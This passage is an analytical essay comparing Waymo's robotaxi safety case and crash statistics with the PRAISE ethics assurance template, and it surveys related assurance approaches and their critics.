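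The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a cyclist swerved to avoid a robotaxi and fell, the injury would not count. Police records also generally leave out vehicles that nothing touched, so the omission need not favour Waymo unless its cars surprise people more often than human drivers do.

This is strong evidence that the cars injure far fewer people than human drivers would on the same streets. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues made the same kind of comparison earlier, at 56.7 million miles, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. However, a crash record covers software already on the road, so Waymo still needs simulations and tests to judge a new version before releasing it.

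The record also covers only physical harm. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), UN and EU rules on automated driving likewise define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, use human driving as the baseline, and do not explicitly account for broader kinds of harm. A company can meet that definition without considering a pedestrian's privacy or a taxi driver's income.

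### The ethics case: PRAISE

Porter, Habli and two colleagues at the University of York (2022) replaced a safety case's top claim about safety with one about ethics. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* presents their template, PRAISE, and illustrates it with an imaginary robotaxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places in an area five miles wide.

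In PRAISE, using a system is ethically acceptable if the people it affects "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it in the intended context". The idea comes from social contract philosophy, particularly the work of T. M. Scanlon. Someone can object to any decision, so an objection counts only if the objector could justify it to other people who are also looking for terms that everyone can accept. A taxi firm that wants to ban robotaxis only to keep its fares high could not justify this to passengers.

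The template uses four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding unjustified harm, respecting autonomy, and justice. Each of the first three has its own argument.

**Benefit.** The assessor lists the groups that should benefit. For each benefit, the assessor establishes what kind it is, how likely it is and how much it matters to the group, and plans how to check that it continues. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's line that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits", so a vague hope of cleaner air does not count.

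**Harm.** The assessor also rates the likelihood and severity of each hazard for each group. Besides injury, the hazards include anxiety, loss of privacy, discrimination, and exploitation of workers in the supply chain.

**Autonomy.** The assessor considers whether the service manipulates or deceives people, whether they can consent or opt out, and whether they can stop or avoid a car that malfunctions. The car should also respond to what matters to the people it affects. For example, a woman travelling alone at night may not want it to pick up a drunken stag party. A trusted regulator may consent on behalf of groups that are impractical to ask, such as pedestrians.

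Each of these arguments produces a matrix, a table of the effects on each group. The table below combines simplified versions of the three matrices for some of the groups. Most of the examples come from Porter and colleagues.

| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier travel, perhaps lower fares | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | Little control over the car or its other passengers |
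| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, filming, poorer detection of some groups | No practical way to opt out |
| Taxi drivers | Few or none without compensation | Loss of work | Little influence over the decision |
| Developer and operator | Profit | Financial, legal and reputational damage | None listed |

The justice argument brings the matrices together. It has three steps:

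1. Remove unacceptable combinations. No group may bear only risk, a group that bears risk for minimal benefit must receive compensation, and nobody's autonomy may be unduly limited. If the operator cannot achieve this, it should not deploy the system.
2. Check that the service does not entrench inequality, for example because disabled people cannot use the cars or poorer residents have to go further for affordable transport.
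3. Reach agreement on what remains. Specialists and affected people, or their representatives, compare their intuitions with ethical principles and practical facts, and change the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. This adapts a method that the philosopher John Rawls called "reflective equilibrium".

Transparency, a fifth principle, supports the others. People need enough information to judge the claims, and it has to be true, relevant and understandable.

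### Pedestrians who bear only risk

According to Waymo's figures, a robotaxi is much less likely than a human driver to hit a pedestrian, so pedestrians benefit even though they do not ride in it. This assumes that robotaxis replace human-driven cars. If a passenger would otherwise have taken the train, the trip adds a car to the street.

Waymo had about 8% as many crashes that injured pedestrians as human drivers would have had (7 ÷ 93). Pedestrians as a group therefore gain if more than about 8% of robotaxi miles, including those without a passenger, replace miles that people would have driven. Most services will probably exceed that share easily, so pedestrians receive a benefit as well as a risk.

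The benefit may be unequal, however. Suppose wheelchair users make up 5% of pedestrians, and robotaxis are four times as likely to injure them as other pedestrians. About one of the seven crashes would then involve a wheelchair user, too few to distinguish from chance. If human drivers hit all pedestrians equally often, they would have injured about five wheelchair users. Robotaxis would therefore have reduced injuries to wheelchair users by about 74% and to other pedestrians by 93%. In a safety case that compares only total injuries, this is an improvement for everyone. Under PRAISE, the operator would also have to justify the difference or reduce it.

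Whether the cars may film everyone they pass is also a separate question from whether they reduce injuries. Porter and colleagues expect the operator to monitor privacy as well as injuries. A pedestrian could reasonably accept cameras that help the car avoid people but reject a company's plan to keep the pictures for ten years and sell them.

### Taxi drivers who lose work

Taxi drivers appear in a safety case only as people who might be in a crash. PRAISE also treats their loss of work as a harm, and Porter and colleagues consider it unacceptable for drivers replaced by robotaxis to receive neither a benefit nor meaningful compensation. As pedestrians, drivers might also gain from safer streets, but that benefit is minimal next to the loss of an income, so the requirement for compensation would still apply. Porter and colleagues suggest retraining the drivers or finding them other work.

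The strength of the drivers' case depends on what they demand. A ban is hard to justify to the pedestrians whom human drivers will injure if robotaxis stay off the road. Compensation is much easier to justify. Suppose a service that makes 10 million trips a year costs 1,000 drivers £10,000 each in annual income. Replacing all of that income would add £1 to the cost of each trip. Passengers and shareholders would struggle to justify making the drivers bear the whole loss.

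One objection is that people do not normally receive compensation for losing business to a competitor. A new metro line also takes customers from taxis, and few cities pay the drivers for that. Perhaps cities should, or perhaps robotaxis are different because they could eliminate an occupation within a few years, leaving drivers little time to retrain. The template leads the assessor to this question, but people can reasonably disagree about the answer.

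### The differences one by one

| Question | Safety case | PRAISE |
|---|---|---|
| What does the operator claim? | The service poses no unreasonable risk | Nobody it affects could reasonably reject it |
| Who counts? | People whom the service could injure | Everyone it affects, including workers |
| Must the operator show a benefit? | No | Yes, for identified groups |
| Can one group's gain offset another's loss? | Yes in an overall crash rate, but separate criteria can limit this | Not if a group is left with only risk; losses may require compensation |
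| What counts as evidence? | Engineering analyses, tests, simulations and crash rates | All of these, plus consultation and evidence about privacy, income and autonomy |
| Who decides? | The operator, and a regulator where the law requires approval | Specialists together with affected people or their representatives |
| Are there thresholds? | Yes for physical risk, though companies may not publish them | Not yet for non-physical harm |

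A fleet of empty robotaxis that circled a city all day without hitting anyone could have an excellent safety case, but its operator would fail under PRAISE because residents would get more traffic and no benefit. Safety and ethics cases differ less under British safety regulation, which defines a tolerable risk as one that society accepts to gain some benefit. But PRAISE requires the operator to identify who receives the benefit.

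Suppose robotaxis cut injuries to car passengers from 100 to 40 a year but raise injuries to cyclists from 20 to 30. The total falls from 120 to 70, so the overall rate improves because the gain for passengers offsets the harm to cyclists. Waymo's separate criterion for vulnerable road users should reveal such a shift, and the company's crash record shows none.

The two cases differ less over thresholds than they seem to. Waymo's published criteria contain no numerical targets, so outsiders cannot check its decision against a limit in either case. The crash rate of human drivers is still a natural baseline for injuries, but there is no similar baseline for the anxiety of sharing a street with driverless cars. The four levels in the Catalan rights assessment could help describe such harms, but they would not determine how much harm is acceptable.

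The hardest difference to overcome may be who decides. In 2021 Waymo proposed that regulation begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends that manufacturers demonstrate safety before a system is in broad use. It also proposes review bodies like those that approve medical research on human subjects. Such a body would be more independent than the manufacturer, but pedestrians and taxi drivers would still need a way to be heard.

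### Safety as a part of ethics

The safety case and the ethics case both use sub-claims and evidence to support claims about one system in one setting. Their conclusions are provisional, so the operator has to keep monitoring the service and revise both cases if circumstances change. Both also accept some residual risk and depend on a judgement about values.

Porter and colleagues regard safety as part of ethics, because avoiding harm is one ethical concern among several, whereas engineers often treat ethics as something to add to safety. In PRAISE, the safety case therefore becomes part of the argument about harm. Waymo's crash record would be evidence of low risk in that argument, and evidence that pedestrians gain in the argument about benefit.

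If safety is only part of ethics, a measure that improves safety can still make a service less acceptable. An operator could lower its crash rate by avoiding neighbourhoods with broken streetlights and faded road markings. Residents would then lose access to the service, and if these neighbourhoods are mostly poor, the justice argument has to address that loss.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) builds the same view into a larger structure. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. PRAISE is at the top, followed by an argument about the whole system, such as the car and the people who support it. Arguments about the individual AI models come below that, with separate templates for single-purpose and general-purpose models.

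The levels let a reader trace a technical requirement back to the people it protects. In a robotaxi case, the claim that all pedestrians benefit fairly could require the car to detect wheelchair users as reliably as other people. That could require enough pictures of wheelchair users in the training data.

Habli and colleagues describe a learning system that recommended doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in dose can be dangerous. The original model recommended large changes in 35% of cases, while doctors had made them in 3% of the same cases. The researchers reduced the model's rate to 8% by penalizing large dose changes during training and adjusting the model's inputs. This shows that a clinical hazard can lead to a specific change in a model. But 8% is still more than twice the doctors' rate, and whether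 that is acceptable depends on the higher-level arguments, including how much patients benefit.

### Does an assurance case only confirm what its authors want?

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to go ahead, so they may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this concern, citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, and hope that publishing Waymo's approach will reduce it. Publication helps critics judge the method, but Waymo still selects most of the results. The duty to report crashes is better protection because Waymo cannot leave out unfavourable ones.

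Assurance cases can also become mere paperwork. A review after the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 warned of this danger. Habli and colleagues concede that there is no conclusive evidence that safety cases work, and that industries have adopted them largely because the idea seems sound. They argue that the main value lies in the habit of thinking about safety openly and continually, which the document alone cannot provide.

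An ethics case is probably more vulnerable to confirmation bias than a safety case, because no police report records a passenger's humiliation or a taxi driver's lost income. One remedy is to agree in advance on results that would count against the service. In an example from Porter and colleagues, the city council publishes air quality data for the area and reconsiders the service if air quality falls below an agreed threshold. The operator could also pay an expert chosen by taxi drivers and residents to write the case against deployment.

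### Are the principles empty?

The critic Luke Munn calls ethical principles for AI meaningless, isolated and toothless. He argues that they use contested words without explaining them, have little connection to what engineers do, and carry no penalty for breaking them.

Porter and colleagues answer that they define their terms, provide a place to weigh conflicts, and leave room in the argument about harm for detailed work such as examining training data. They expect companies to take the principles more seriously as regulators adopt them. They claim only that the principles are a promising route to ethical systems, and accept that other approaches could work.

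The definitions are only partly convincing. The template forbids "undue" limits on autonomy but leaves open what counts as undue. The rule that no group may bear only risk is much more substantive, since it can block a deployment even when the total benefit is large. The reply to the "toothless" objection is the weakest, because a template cannot make a company follow it. A regulator would have to require the case and be able to refuse a licence.

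Other critics think that hard cases are unique and that people should judge them by comparison with clearer ones. Porter and colleagues consider this compatible with their principles, which also depend on judgement. For example, comparing robotaxis with a new metro line can help people apply the principles.

### Who speaks for the people affected?

Porter and colleagues worry that the parties with "the deepest pockets" could dominate the discussion. They consider Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing their place in society, but doubt that a robotaxi executive and a taxi driver could reason that way. They recommend giving the most vulnerable groups adequate representation and including an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on what everyone could accept.

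This helps, but somebody has to choose the representatives and pay the ethicist. A large taxi company may claim to speak for drivers while wanting to buy robotaxis itself. Consultation also does not guarantee influence. Amsterdam met several times with its Participation Council about the city's welfare model but still rejected the council's main objection.

Under the template's definition of acceptability, only reasonable objections count, but the final discussion ends when no party has to accept an unpalatable compromise. Taken literally, that condition for ending the discussion gives an unreasonable participant a veto. If the chair can overrule that person, the outcome depends on the chair's judgement of what is reasonable, so the case should record the objection and why the chair rejected it.

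### What PRAISE has yet to show

Because the robotaxi service was imaginary, no real pedestrians or drivers tested the process. Porter and colleagues say their main practical limitation is the lack of specific ways to measure benefits, non-physical harms and limits on autonomy. They also leave open whether there should be thresholds for such harms and what those should be. An operator can use the template to find unanswered questions, but will often have no agreed way to answer them.

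Whom a case should cover is also an open question. Porter and colleagues ask whether it should include the people who mine the metals for a car's computers, the people who label the pictures that train it, and future generations. Including them all could make the analysis unmanageable, but leaving them out could let a service pass because its worst effects occur far away.

They propose testing PRAISE by whether people can complete it in practice, whether it reveals problems other methods miss, and whether it leads to changes that make the effects fairer. These are sensible tests that a city could apply in a pilot. Three years later, Habli and colleagues still saw an "urgent need" for case studies of safety cases for real AI systems.

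### Other ways to assure ethics

Habli and colleagues describe Christopher Burr and David Leslie's ethical assurance as a "bottom-up" alternative to PRAISE. Porter and colleagues explain that in such approaches, directly affected people help to design the argument itself. PRAISE provides the structure first and involves them in completing and revising it. Taxi drivers who helped to design the argument might make a secure income one of its main claims, whereas in PRAISE it would be one entry in a matrix. However, two cities could produce very different arguments, which a regulator would find harder to compare.

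Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, address the narrower problem of how to turn an ethical aim into a design decision. They describe ten "risk profiles", each a policy for which risks to reduce first. One gives priority to crashes that could kill many people, and another to risks to a chosen group, such as children.

Two profiles illustrate different understandings of fairness. Suppose cyclists suffer 10 injuries per million trips and car passengers 4. A developer who wants fairness in improvement might cut both rates by 2, to 8 and 2. A developer who wants fairness in outcome would first try to bring the cyclists' rate close to 4. Both could claim to be fair, so the case should record which profile the developer chose.

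Menon and Alexander also want developers to record selfish motives, such as fear of being the first company whose driverless car injures a child. This lets people judge the motive and the resulting behaviour separately. The developers must still argue that the car's behaviour complies with legal, social and ethical norms. But the method has no equivalent of PRAISE's rule that no group may bear only risk, so a developer could clearly document an unfair choice and still make it.

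The translation can easily go wrong, as one of their examples shows. For developers who want to meet carbon targets, they recommend a profile that gives priority to avoiding immediate harms. But the developers in the example choose a fuel that may irritate people's lungs now over one that may damage the environment, which is the opposite of what the profile requires.

Menon and Alexander qualify their top claim with "so far as is reasonably practicable", as in ALARP, because they think no car can be completely ethical. This qualification is reasonable for accidental harm but fits deliberate wrongs poorly, since a company should not be able to defend secret discrimination by saying that stopping it would cost too much.

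### Testing third-party assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for having people from outside the project team assess a system. The prototype has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each role, a table for rating practices from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and a template for the final report. The assessment covers a system from the first idea to monitoring in use, and rates both how people worked and what they produced.

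The prototype mainly measures good practice, so someone could still reasonably reject a system with a high grade. The prototype also covers whether the system brings a net benefit over current practice, but a net benefit can still leave one group worse off, which PRAISE is meant to prevent.

Unlike PRAISE, the prototype has been tried on real systems. The researchers interviewed four employees about a large company's tool for tagging business documents and seven people about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The company had already abandoned its tool. Managers had pushed for it partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". An outside assessment at the start might have saved the company the expense. At the housing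 agency, a staff member who used the tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

Six specialists in assurance, auditing or governance also gave their opinions of the framework after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought it was comprehensive and that professionals would be able to use it, though one found it too general. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance. Such reluctance is a serious obstacle for a voluntary process, especially among companies with the most to hide.

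Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. The researchers who developed the framework also ran both trials and used the first to improve it. They did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so the trials tested the interviews much more than the assessment of outcomes. They also did not interview anyone who needed housing. The staff member who wanted to know the tool's effects doubted that the people seeking help would understand the questions at all.
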